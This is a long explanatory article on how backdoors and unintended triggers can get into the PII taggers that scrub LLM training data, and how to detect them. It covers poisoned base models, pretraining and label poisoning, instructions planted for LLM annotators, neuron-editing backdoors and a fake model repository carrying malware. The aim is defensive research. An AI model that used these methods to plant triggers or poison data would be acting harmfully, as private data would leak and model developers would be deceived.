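# Backdoors in the PII taggers that clean training data: how triggers get in, and how to find and trace them

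## What a PII tagger does and what a backdoor in it would be

A PII tagger is a program or model that marks personally identifiable information (PII) in text, such as a private person's name, phone number, address or account number. Builders of training sets for language models run these taggers over web text, and a later step masks or removes whatever the tagger marked. They do this because web text is full of personal details and language models can reproduce details from their training data, as Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues note in *Dolma* (2024), their paper on an open corpus of three trillion tokens.

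A backdoor in a tagger is a hidden fault that someone planted. The tagger works on ordinary text but fails on text with a particular string, format or style. Ordinary training can produce much the same fault without an attacker. In either case, the tagger's average benchmark score can stay high, because the benchmark may contain few or no texts with the feature that triggers the failure.

### One page on its way into a training set

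Suppose someone advertises a used bicycle on a hobby forum and leaves their full name and phone number. Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls, stores the page in a web-archive file. A corpus builder must first extract the prose from the HTML. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a pipeline for a multilingual corpus that drops pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of adult sites, extracts the text with the tool trafilatura, and then identifies the language with fastText, a small classifier. About 40% of the documents pass the pipeline's threshold for English.

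Most pages are removed before training. For the web part of the data in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open family of language models, the builders started with 252.6 billion documents. They used simple rules to remove pages that were too short or too long, repeated themselves, consisted largely of symbols, contained spam phrases or were not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deduplication cut this to 9.7 billion. A quality classifier then scored each remaining document so that the builders could draw more heavily on the better tiers.

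Forum software often prints the same footer on every page, and a short footer can survive deduplication. *Olmo 3* removes repeated strings of 500 bytes or more, and removes shorter ones only where they sit between longer repeats. A one-line footer is well under 500 bytes.

Pipelines run the PII step at different points. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a pipeline for a Turkish model that masks PII in the same pass as the language check, the quality rules and the quality classifier, and deduplicates afterwards. Soldaini and colleagues also filter PII before their last step, which removes repeated paragraphs. If a footer makes the tagger miss a phone number, later deduplication can strip the footer from most pages but leave the number, so that someone who inspects only the finished corpus finds the leaked number but not the footer that caused the leak.

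Builders also differ in what they do with the text a tagger marks. Soldaini and colleagues replace PII spans with placeholders if a document has five or fewer, and delete the document if it has more. (A span is a continuous stretch of text that receives one label, such as a full name.) *Common Corpus* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text, substitutes fictitious but realistic values, because placeholders change the format of the text that the language model learns from. *Olmo 3* doesn't use span tagging for its collection of academic PDFs. One language model reads the first page and decides whether it contains sensitive PII, a smaller one reads the first 5,000 characters and classifies the type of document, and a set of rules combines the answers. The rules keep a conference paper that names its authors' employers but remove a bank statement. This step removed 4.9% of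 the PDFs that reached it. The effect of one wrong decision therefore ranges from a stray placeholder to the loss of a whole document.

### Patterns and learned taggers

The oldest kind of tagger is a set of regular expressions, which are patterns such as "ten digits, with optional brackets and dashes". Soldaini and colleagues used them to find e-mail addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers. They judged model-based detectors impractical for a corpus as large as theirs, and accepted some loss of accuracy in return for speed. Patterns need adjusting even for the kinds of PII they suit best. *Common Corpus* used Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for PII, which with its base settings recognised only 55–60% of the texts that contained phone numbers, because people write phone numbers in so many ways. Custom patterns raised that to 85%.

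Names are harder, since no pattern separates "Greta Fontaine" from any other pair of capitalised words. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested several designs on 100 synthetic resumes containing 900 PII values. Regular expressions, with a rule that removed the name of the resume's known owner, caught 800. They missed the 100 names of referees, whom the system did not know in advance. Three designs that added a trained name recogniser caught all 900, taking a median of 13 to 38 milliseconds per document, compared with 0.2 for the regular expressions. The perfect score is weak evidence, because a single generator wrote all the resumes to one layout and drew the referees from a list of five names. But the regular expressions' failure on names agrees with *PIIBench* (2026), a benchmark merged from ten datasets, which reports that rule-based systems fail on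 names in free text and on usernames in logs.

Three measures recur in these comparisons. Recall is the share of the PII that the tagger finds, and precision is the share of the items it marks that are PII. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

A learned tagger gets its rules from labelled examples. For the code corpus in *StarCoder* (2023), 1,399 crowd workers marked PII in 12,000 source files, and the developers then trained a small pretrained model (the base model) further on those labels. On e-mail addresses, the tagger barely beat the patterns, with an F1 of 98.15% against 96.83%. On secret keys, it reached 70.41%, while the patterns reached only 6.74% because fewer than 4% of the strings they marked were real keys. Tagging 815 GB of text took 800 GPU-hours.

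Other projects reuse taggers like this one. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) applied the same model and redaction logic, unchanged, to source code, pull requests, issues and StackOverflow posts, so any blind spot in the original tagger carried over.

For an auditor, the important difference between the two kinds is whether the rules can be read. Anyone can read a regular expression and see what it will miss. The same is true of the handwritten rule that the *StarCoder* developers added to their learned tagger, which counts a name only if it contains a space and so will miss one-word names. The rest of a learned tagger's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that training fitted to the examples. If those examples contain an unintended regularity, training can build it into the weights without any line of code recording it.

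### How Privacy Filter labels a text

Privacy Filter is a learned tagger that OpenAI released in April 2026 with open weights and a licence that permits commercial use. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI first pretrained an ordinary language model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). It then replaced the model's output layer with one that scores privacy labels, let each token draw on the text after it as well as before it, and trained the result on labelled text, some of it labelled by a larger OpenAI model. The tagger has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, because each layer sends a token through 4 of its 128 specialised sub-networks.

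This design is called token classification. The model writes no text. It reads the whole input in one pass and gives every token a score for every possible label. There are eight categories of PII: private person, address, e-mail, phone, URL and date, plus account number and secret (a password or access key). To keep track of where a span starts and stops, each category comes in four versions, known with the background label as BIOES tags:

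- B marks the first token of a span, I a token inside it, and E the last.
- S marks a span that consists of a single token.
- O, for "outside", marks everything that is not PII.

The tagger has 33 classes, made up of eight categories in four versions each plus one background label, so it produces a table of T × 33 scores for a text of T tokens. Users of the tagger hosted by Triton AI, a service of the University of California San Diego, receive only this table. Triton AI's *Privacy Filter* page warns that choosing the highest-scoring class for each token separately can produce inconsistent spans, and that users must still decode the scores and match the tokens to the text before they can redact anything.

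Within one layer, a token uses information from at most 128 tokens on either side. Over eight layers, information can in principle travel about 1,000 tokens. A line at the bottom of a forum page can therefore influence how the model scores a name several paragraphs higher up.

Decoding turns the table into spans. OpenAI uses a constrained Viterbi decoder, which looks for the sequence of labels with the highest total score among all the sequences that obey the BIOES rules. A span that opens with B must close with E, for instance, and E cannot follow O. The total for a sequence is the sum of its token scores plus a bias for each step from one label to the next:

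total(y₁ … y_T) = Σ score_t(y_t) + Σ bias(y_{t−1} → y_t)

Six such biases let users trade recall against precision. Their default is zero, according to Software Mansion's *Interface*, which documents a programming interface for the model. A positive bias on the step from O to O makes the decoder stay on the background label more often, which reduces false alarms.

On PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark in several languages, Privacy Filter has a token-level F1 of 0.960, with a precision of 0.940 and a recall of 0.980. OpenAI noticed that many apparent errors were faults in the benchmark's labels and scored the model again on a corrected version, where its F1 was 0.974. To correct the labels, OpenAI had a reasoning model review spans that Privacy Filter had marked and the benchmark had not, and it found about 10,000 missing labels. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and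 agreed with all of them. On labelled spans that Privacy Filter had missed, the reasoning model agreed with humans only 85% of the time, and OpenAI left those labels alone. The correction could therefore remove false positives but hardly any misses, and nearly all of the gain is in precision. The August version of the card, by de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), gives the same scores. When whole spans must match with exact boundaries, F1 is 0.926 before correction and 0.942 after.

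These figures describe one kind of text. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the model on 32 benchmarks and found an exact-span F1 of 0.855 on synthetic PII data from the group behind PII-Masking-300k, but 0.464 on synthetic medical consultations. Part of the drop occurs because the medical dataset labels only the author's own details as PII, so tagging other people's names counts as a false alarm. Recall on the consultations was still 0.818. F1 for persons ranged from 0.795 on financial documents to 0.394 on English customer-support text. A headline score is an average over a particular mixture of texts, so the model can score much lower on some of them.

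### How a name can vanish between scores and output

As an example, suppose a tagger with one category, person, labels the three-token text "Call Ben Morgan". Each token can get one of five labels, so there are 125 possible label sequences, of which 13 obey the BIOES rules. The scores below are made up, and all biases and any scores not shown are zero.

| Token | Normal scores | Scores after the shift |
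|---|---|---|
| Call | O 5.0 | O 5.0 |
| Ben | O 1.0, B 4.0, S 0.5 | O 3.5, B 1.5, S 0.5 |
| Morgan | O 2.0, E 3.0, S 0.5 | O 2.0, E 3.0, S 0.5 |

With the normal scores, the sequence O-B-E totals 5.0 + 4.0 + 3.0 = 12.0. The next best sequence, O-O-O, totals 5.0 + 1.0 + 2.0 = 8.0. So the decoder returns "Ben Morgan" as one span, and the pipeline masks it.

Suppose a line elsewhere on the page changes only the scores for "Ben", lowering B by 2.5 and raising O by 2.5. The score for the sequence O-B-E drops to 9.5 and the score for O-O-O rises to 10.5, so the tagger outputs O-O-O. That output tags no person, so the full name goes into the training set.

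The scores for "Morgan" have not changed, and "end of a name" (E) is still its best label. But an E needs a B before it, and choosing B for "Ben" now lowers the total score too much. Labelling "Morgan" as a one-token name doesn't help either, since O-O-S totals only 9.0. The decoder's constraint on label order normally tidies up ragged boundaries, but here it means that a change in one token's scores leaves both tokens untagged. The masked text shows only that the whole name was missed, while the table of scores shows that "Morgan" still scores highest as the end of a name.

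Decoder settings can have a similar effect. With the normal scores, a bias of 2.5 on the step from O to O adds 5.0 to O-O-O, because that sequence takes the step twice. Its total rises to 13.0, above the correct answer's 12.0. In the shifted case, a bias of 1.5 in favour of entering a span makes the decoder tag the name again, with a score of 11.0 against 10.5 for O-O-O. So a tagger's test result means little unless the tester also records the decoder settings.

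### Triggers

The line that changed the scores for "Ben" is a trigger, which is a feature of the input that changes the tagger's output across many texts although it should not matter. A trigger can be a string, a format, a writing style or the length of the text. The definition requires an effect across many texts in order to exclude ordinary mistakes. For example, OpenAI announced Privacy Filter with a sample e-mail whose masked version hides a product launch date as a private date, though according to the model card, that label is only for dates that identify a private person. This looks like a mistake or a broad reading of the label, and nothing suggests that a removable feature of the e-mail caused it.

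The words "should not matter" also distinguish a trigger from relevant context. The phrase "my home number is" is evidence that the digits after it are a phone number, so a tagger can properly use it when deciding whether to mark them, but a copyright line at the foot of the page is not evidence about whether "Ben Morgan" is a person.

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is one that someone put into the model on purpose, while an unintended trigger comes from ordinary training, without an attacker. Tests of a tagger's behaviour alone may not show which kind it has. A tagger can respond to a footer in the same way whether an attacker arranged it or an annotator skipped a batch.

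To measure how strong a trigger is, an auditor runs the same texts with and without it:

trigger effect rate = (spans tagged correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it) ÷ (spans tagged correctly without the trigger)

A rate of 0 means the feature changes none of the tagger's correct decisions, and a rate of 1 means it changes all of them. Papers on planted triggers report a similar figure, called the attack success rate. The calculation excludes spans that the tagger gets wrong in both conditions, so a weak tagger does not look backdoored just because it is weak.

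A trigger can make the tagger miss names or numbers it would otherwise find, so that private details end up in the training data. It can also cause over-masking, where the tagger marks harmless text. To measure over-masking, the auditor counts harmless stretches that the tagger correctly left unmarked. This rate is best reported separately, because a single number would be confusing for a trigger that both hides names and masks product codes.

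Over-masking is less harmful to a person's privacy than a leak, but it can do damage without anyone noticing. The name recogniser that Yashwant and colleagues used tagged the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, and they had to add a list of words to ignore. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a worse case in a technical-support assistant at a government agency. The assistant's developers had automatically extracted a list of usernames from their records, and the list included two common Romanian words by mistake. For eleven days the system masked those words wherever they occurred, degrading some 3,000 passages, until somebody happened to see one. The error came from a dictionary rather than a trained model, but it shows how long over-masking can last when people watch only for leaks. The damage is greater when heavily marked documents are deleted. Under a rule like that of Soldaini and colleagues,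 six false marks are enough to remove a whole document, so a learned tagger with an over-masking trigger could remove one website or one style of writing from a corpus.

### The footer example

This example and its numbers are invented. A team trains a tagger on 500,000 labelled passages, 400 of which come from one mirror of a forum (a copy hosted on another site). All 400 have the same footer, which appears nowhere else in the training data, and the names and phone numbers in them are wrongly labelled "background" instead of PII.

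Training adjusts the tagger's weights to reproduce the labels. The labels mark names in 499,600 passages and mark nothing in the other 400, which are 0.08% of the total. The footer appears in all 400 and in no others. A tagger that learns to mark names except where the footer appears therefore fits the labels better than one that always marks names.

The finished tagger has a recall of 0.98 on text without the footer and 0.10 on text with it. Out of 1,000 PII spans, it finds 980 without the footer and 100 with it. If those 100 are among the 980, the footer causes the tagger to miss 880 spans it would otherwise find, and the trigger effect rate is 880 ÷ 980, or about 0.90.

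In the text that the team goes on to clean, the footer appears in 0.05% of passages. Assuming that these contain as much PII as any others, overall recall is

0.9995 × 0.98 + 0.0005 × 0.10 = 0.97956

or 0.9796 after rounding, where a tagger without the fault would have 0.980. For the people who posted on that forum, protection has almost disappeared, and the average has moved by less than half a thousandth.

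No benchmark is likely to detect that fall in recall. In a test set with 10,000 PII spans, a recall of 0.98 has a standard error of about 0.0014, three times the size of the fall. Correcting labels in PII-Masking-300k raised Privacy Filter's recall from 98.04% to 98.08%, by OpenAI's figures, a change about as large as the one the footer causes. These comparisons assume that the footer is as common in the test passages as in the corpus, about one passage in 2,000. A synthetic benchmark, whose authors have never seen the forum, would include no such passages, and the tagger would score its full 0.98.

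## How a planted trigger can enter the tagger

No one appears to have publicly documented a planted trigger in a PII tagger that cleans training data. The closest known incident is a fake copy of Privacy Filter that someone uploaded in spring 2026 to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), an analysis by the security firm HiddenLayer, describes password-stealing malware in the fake copy but reports no trigger in the weights.

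The lack of known backdoors in PII taggers is only mildly reassuring, because a planted trigger barely changes benchmark scores and a victim might never look further. But an attacker has less obvious reasons to target a PII tagger than a spam filter, since getting past a spam filter benefits the attacker immediately. The evidence that someone could plant a trigger comes from other models, mainly text classifiers, name recognisers and coding agents. It suggests that an attacker could tamper with the base model, its training text, the labels, a later round of fine-tuning or the files that users download.

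### The base model

Developers usually build a learned tagger on a pretrained base model. Someone who can change that model's weights before the developer downloads them can plant a trigger without seeing any of the developer's data.

Early attacks of this kind tied the trigger to a label for one task. If an attacker taught a base model to answer "not spam" whenever a trigger appeared, the attack didn't work against a developer who used the model to recognise names. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, instead tied the trigger to the model's internal representation, which is the list of numbers that the model computes for each token and passes to the output layer. They trained a model to match an untouched copy on ordinary text, but to produce a fixed list of numbers whenever the trigger appeared.

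The developer's own training then completes the attack. When the trigger is present, the new output layer always receives the same numbers, so it gives the same label regardless of the rest of the text. In the researchers' example, a model for product reviews rates a sentence praising *Don Quixote* as negative because the book's title is the trigger. Training on clean data may not undo this, because the data don't contain the trigger and so training does little to change the model's response to it.

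The attacker can't choose the label in advance, since it depends on the output layer the developer trains. Shen and colleagues planted several triggers with different fixed representations, so that some would probably produce a useful label. For a PII tagger, that label would usually be "background". The attacker would have to try the triggers on the finished tagger to find one that hides names, which is easy if the tagger is public.

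Shen and colleagues tested the method on 12 text-classification datasets and on named entity recognition, which is close to PII tagging because both tasks label every token. They report that it worked on both kinds of task and on several base models, including BERT, XLNet and BART. They also confirmed the threat by publishing a backdoored model on Hugging Face. They measured how many times the trigger had to appear in a text to cause an error, so a single occurrence may not be enough.

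These results are from 2021, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment on a tagger built like Privacy Filter. Turning a language model into a tagger, as OpenAI did, could weaken a planted response or leave it intact.

Also in 2021, Yang, Li and colleagues showed in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* that an attacker could plant a backdoor by altering a single word's embedding, the vector with which a model first represents that word. They needed no data from the victim's task, and the model lost almost no accuracy on clean text. However, they tested sentiment analysis and sentence-pair classification, which assign one label to a whole input. A tagger makes a separate decision for each token, so the trigger word would have to change its decisions about names elsewhere on the page.

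A backdoor can also affect tasks its author never had in mind. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) measured how backdoored pretrained models behaved on unrelated classification tasks. In four of the reported settings, one class received 8% to 14% of the outputs without the trigger and more than 99.7% with it. A developer could therefore inherit a fault from a base model that someone tampered with for a different purpose.

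A developer can block this route by getting the base model directly from the organisation that trained it and checking that the file is identical to the original. OpenAI pretrained Privacy Filter's base model itself, so an outsider would have needed access to OpenAI's systems to plant a trigger in it. Users who fine-tune Privacy Filter further face the same risk as the victims in Shen and colleagues' attack, because Privacy Filter is their base model.

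### Text that the base model learned from

An attacker who can't change the weights may still be able to influence the pretraining text. Earlier attacks did this by buying web addresses that datasets pointed to, or by editing Wikipedia. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern pretraining corpus, and examines a broader method in which outsiders post text on other people's pages. They don't need their own website or an account with the corpus builder.

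A small amount of such text can plant a backdoor in a language model. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack worked about equally well on the larger models, although they were trained on far more clean text. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* quotes Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, as explaining that success depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data.

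More complicated behaviour seems to need more poisoned text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors in agents, language models that can operate software. The poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, which would be three billion tokens in a corpus the size of Dolma. The backdoors survived later training on clean examples, on preferences between answers and on tasks with checkable results. With the same share of poison, the attack worked better on larger models.

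The figure of 250 does not carry over directly to a small supervised tagger. A language model learns to predict the next token, so a document that puts the trigger before the attacker's chosen text is a complete training example of the backdoor. A tagger learns from both text and labels, and someone who posts 250 forum pages supplies only the text. If the annotators mark the names on those pages correctly, the tagger learns from them to ignore the footer.

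A tagger that starts from a poisoned language model is a harder case. The backdoor makes the language model write certain words, but a tagger outputs labels instead of text. Since the original output layer is gone, the backdoor could affect Privacy Filter's labels only through whatever remained of it in the layers below. The later training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* is weaker evidence than it seems about whether a backdoor would survive this change, because its models kept generating text throughout.

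Privacy Filter is within the range of model sizes that Souly and colleagues studied, but it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for any one token. It could take more or fewer than 250 poisoned documents to affect such a tagger, and no one appears to have measured the number.

Standard quality filters may do little to keep poisoned text out of a corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared three published collections of poisoned text with their clean counterparts and found that survival rates under standard filters differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. In one collection, product reviews with a rare trigger word, survival fell by 3.4 points under a set of individual filters and did not fall under full curation pipelines. The entire drop came from a perplexity filter, which removes text that a language model predicts poorly, and the published pipelines don't include one.

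The same work tested text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted material aimed at AI training. A widely used quality classifier scored 42.6% of it above the threshold for keeping a document, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) likewise finds that selecting data by quality reduces the amount of poison but doesn't reliably keep it out.

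*Winter Soldier* (2025) reports a counterexample, in which a quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality. But the researchers had not tried to disguise those texts, which were also an unusual kind of poison that never contains its own trigger. Filters probably stop careless attackers more often than careful ones. Corpus builders get better protection from controlling where the text comes from, for example by giving less weight to anonymous web pages. A developer who downloads a finished base model can't do this and has to rely on what its makers did.

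### Labels

Labels are the most direct way to plant a trigger in a supervised tagger, because the tagger is trained to reproduce them. The 400 wrongly labelled forum passages in the footer example could come from a dishonest annotator, someone with access to a labelling company's files, or a public dataset that an attacker had edited. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier result in which 100 poisoned examples let an attacker use trigger phrases to steer a language model's predictions on a range of tasks. Those examples, which taught the model to follow instructions, are closer to a tagger's training data than raw web pages are, although the model still produced text rather than a label for each token.

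Many developers now have a large language model label their data, which may let outsiders influence the labels without access to anyone's files. De Bourcy and colleagues used a model from the GPT-5 family to annotate unlabelled public data. They used two prompt formats, one asking for a structured list of spans and their positions and the other for tags inserted into the text. They ran each format with the model's reasoning set to medium and to high, and they don't explain how they settled disagreements between the four combinations.

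The annotating model labels text that strangers wrote. Someone could post a page that describes a real person's phone number as a sample number, or that contains an instruction addressed to any AI system reading it. If either one leads the annotator to leave the number unmarked, that mistake becomes training data for the tagger.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this attack on a PII annotator, but similar cases offer some evidence. OpenAI tested its Privacy Filter tagger on 178 sentences with misleading descriptions, such as a long account number introduced as a sequence of dice rolls, and the tagger found only 69% of the PII. A larger model that reasons about the context may be harder to fool. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a model that produces training data can pass on an attack. In one scenario, a teacher model works in an environment that the attacker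 has tampered with, and its demonstrations carry a backdoor into the model trained on them. The backdoored agents leaked confidential user information more than 80% of the time. The demonstrations recorded agents' actions, so the result supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how often it would work on PII labels.

Running the annotator four times helps with only some errors. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of missing a particular name, independently of the others. All four runs miss it with probability 0.05⁴, or about six in a million, so comparing the runs exposes nearly every such miss.

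Now suppose the forum footer misleads the model and makes each run miss the name 90% of the time. Even if the runs are otherwise independent:

probability that all four miss = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

probability that at least three miss = 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 ≈ 0.95

A developer who keeps only labels on which all four runs agree would accept the wrong label for 66% of these names. A majority vote would mislabel 95% of them. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how checking for agreement catches errors that vary from run to run but misses errors with a common cause. Four runs of one model family share training data and tendencies, so a text that misleads one will often mislead the others. Using two prompt formats can catch problems such as a miscounted position, but the model still reads the same misleading page in both.

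An annotator from another developer gives a better check to the extent that its blind spots differ. People can also check samples, but a small random sample can easily miss the fault. In the footer example, the faulty passages make up 0.08% of the data, so a random sample of 100 passages has only about an 8% chance of including at least one. A reviewer who takes a few passages from every website would find the fault much sooner.

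Synthetic data have some built-in protection. OpenAI made part of Privacy Filter's training set by inserting known values into passages, then used automated checks to remove examples with missing or extra spans. Such checks can work because the developer already knows the correct labels, whereas for real web text the annotator's labels may be the only ones available.

### Later fine-tuning and edited weights

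Organisations often fine-tune a tagger for their own documents, which takes little data. On a set of synthetic medical and legal texts, Privacy Filter's token-level F1 was 0.545 as released. Training on 1% of the set's training examples raised it to 0.879, and training on 10% raised it to 0.962. Anyone who supplies even a small fine-tuning set therefore has a great deal of influence over the finished tagger.

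A trigger can be a kind of text rather than a string that an auditor can search for. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes code-repair models that a security researcher fine-tuned to work normally on most projects but insert an extra line into Linux kernel code. The models recognised the kernel from file paths and coding style, and the researcher also trained them on other operating-system kernels so that those would not trigger the insertion. A tagger could in principle be trained in the same way to fail on text with one website's layout or one community's writing style.

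Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. *Malice in Agentland* reports that its backdoors got past four guardrail models, which screen what an agent reads or does, and a defence that examines weights. A team that accepts fine-tuning data from outside therefore has good reason to record who supplied each batch and to keep a copy of the tagger from before each round of fine-tuning, so that it can compare the versions before and after.

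An attacker with access to a checkpoint may not need any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a way to plant a backdoor in a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons. The method, called Lazarus, uses neurons that are rarely active, so the edit hardly affects ordinary behaviour. In one demonstration, a change of date triggered the agent to download and run the attacker's code. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the method in a real attack.

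The attacker must be able to overwrite the stored weights, which a stolen account or a breach of the storage system would allow. In Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration, the attack makes an agent write a command. To make a tagger miss names, an edit would have to raise the score of the background (non-PII) label when the trigger appears. That looks simpler than making an agent write a command, but the demonstration did not cover taggers.

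Microsoft's main recommendation is to compare every checkpoint with the model it supposedly derives from, before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes to a few vectors. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot suspicious edits when asked to look for them, but it considers detection reliable only when the original weights are available for comparison. The comparison can't reveal a trigger that was already in the supposed original. It may also miss one that came in through poisoned fine-tuning data, because training on that data can spread the change across many weights.

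### Hosted classifiers and attacks that plant nothing

Some organisations offer a classifier only as an online service and keep the weights private. This prevents outsiders from editing the model, but Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, show that an outsider can sometimes exploit behaviour the model already has. Their attacker can only submit inputs and read the results, and can't see the weights, change the training or watch other people's queries.

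Their tool starts with random alterations to an image, such as changing the colour or brightness of certain regions. It sends the altered images to the classifier, keeps the alterations that bring the classifier's outputs closer to the pattern the attacker wants, and varies those to produce the next set. The researchers used it to make a classifier of handwritten digits distinguish between letters. They also turned a commercial-grade filter for sexual images into a rough detector of a face's demographic group. The filter's developers had never trained it to do this, but its outputs already differed slightly between groups, and the alterations made the difference usable.

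Cerreta and Costa call this a backdoor, although nobody planted anything in the model. The closest equivalent for a PII tagger would be for an outsider to search for a phrase or layout that already makes the tagger miss names, then add it to web pages. The experiments used only image classifiers. Text is harder to alter in one respect, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole word or character. However, if the tagger's weights are public, an attacker can run any number of trials in private.

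Checking where the model came from does not stop this attack, because the model is genuine. A hosted service can slow the search by limiting queries and watching for long series of near-identical inputs. Cerreta and Costa conclude that defenders currently have no effective countermeasure. For a tagger, looking for such weaknesses before an attacker does and retraining the tagger to remove them is more promising.

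A corpus builder who sends text to a hosted tagger doesn't have the weights, so they can't check whether the operator has replaced them. The builder can save the tagger's scores on a fixed set of test passages, then rerun the passages before each large job to see whether the scores have changed. This would reveal many ordinary updates, but it would miss a planted trigger unless one of the passages happened to contain it.

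### The download

The fake Privacy Filter shows how easily users can end up with the wrong files. Its repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to the real document. The main difference was an instruction to run a script. On Windows, that script fetched further programs, the last of which collected browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. On Linux and macOS, the attempt failed without an error message.

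The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download count is therefore a poor measure of how many people installed the malware, and a high count is poor evidence that a repository is genuine. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

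This was an attack on the user's computer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates malicious code in a model's files from behaviour that the model has learned. The usual protections for downloads mostly deal with the code, or with whether a file has changed:

| Protection | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents) | The file is identical to the one from which someone computed the published hash | Whether that file was clean, and whether the published hash came from the real developer |
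| Digital signature | Someone with access to a particular private key signed this exact file | Whether an attacker had access to the key or to the system that built the file |
| Safe weight format, such as safetensors | Loading the weights does not run hidden code | How the model behaves, and what other scripts in the repository do |

A hash is useful only if it comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Whoever copied OpenAI's model card could also have published a hash of the fake files. The function that fetched the malware even had a name suggesting that it verified file hashes. A safe weight format would not have helped either, because the malware came through a separate script that users ran themselves.

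Signatures and official accounts don't protect users when an attacker gets inside the publisher's systems. On 17 November 2026, two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package appeared on the Python Package Index, the main public source of Python software. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the package had about 190,000 downloads a month and kept working normally while the added code stole credentials. The attacker published the second version after the index had quarantined the first. A user who checked only that the package came from Microsoft's account would have accepted both.

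The stolen material included credential files for Hugging Face. A thief with a model developer's login might be able to replace the weights in a genuine repository with ones that contain a trigger. Users can protect themselves by recording the hash of a version they have examined and refusing any other until they have examined that too. Microsoft is also developing cryptographic signatures for checking a model's integrity, according to the Russian news report *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026). A signature would reveal that someone had altered the weights after signing, unless the thief also had the signing key.

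*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that safe formats and file scanners address only code that runs while a model loads, and argues that none could recognise a conditional behaviour in the weights before its trigger appears. That is fair for tools that inspect files, but comparing the weights with a clean original can still reveal an edit, as Microsoft found with Lazarus.

None of these protections can detect a trigger that was already in the weights when the developer released them. If the team in the footer example published its tagger, the hash would match, the signature would be valid and the weights would load safely. But the tagger would still miss nine out of ten names and phone numbers on pages with the footer.

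## How a trigger can arise without an attacker

The tagger in the footer example ignored names near the footer because doing so matched its training labels, regardless of who was responsible for them. A model can learn to use any feature that tends to occur with a particular label in the training examples, because using it reduces errors on those examples even if the feature has nothing to do with the label. Researchers call such a link a spurious correlation when it holds in the training data but not in the texts people later use the model on.

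SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, contains a well-documented case. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the label states whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, measured how strongly each word in the hypotheses went with each label, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

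PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) ÷ (p(word) × p(label))]

PMI is positive if the word and the label occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction. When the researchers put "nobody" in front of hypotheses that followed from their premises, one model's accuracy on those pairs fell from 89.49% to 0.03%.

"Nobody" is an awkward example because it can change what a sentence means, so a good model should sometimes react to it. "Championship" is a clearer example, and it cut the same model's accuracy to 0.83%. The researchers found both words by searching for weaknesses in two models, but words taken directly from the PMI ranking also worked. The word "tv", for example, cut one model's accuracy to 1.45%. Someone could have predicted that failure from word counts in the training data, without seeing the model.

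No word did comparable damage to pairs labelled contradiction, where the five best triggers lowered accuracy by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models recognise entailment by the words the two sentences share, and a fixed word can't add shared words to every pair. So the errors a fixed string can cause depend on the shortcuts the model could learn from its training data.

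### Shortcuts in PII training data

No one seems to have done a comparable analysis of a PII tagger, but the way people make PII data suggests several places where shortcuts could form.

Privacy makes real examples hard to share, so developers often generate synthetic ones. *SPY* (Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov, 2025) describes one such dataset. A language model, Llama-3-70B, writes a legal question or a medical consultation. It then rewrites the text to include placeholders for the author's details, for instance in a sentence that begins "I can be reached at". The software library Faker fills the placeholders with realistic values. Finally, the language model adds details that don't belong to the author, such as a company's web address, and these stay unlabelled.

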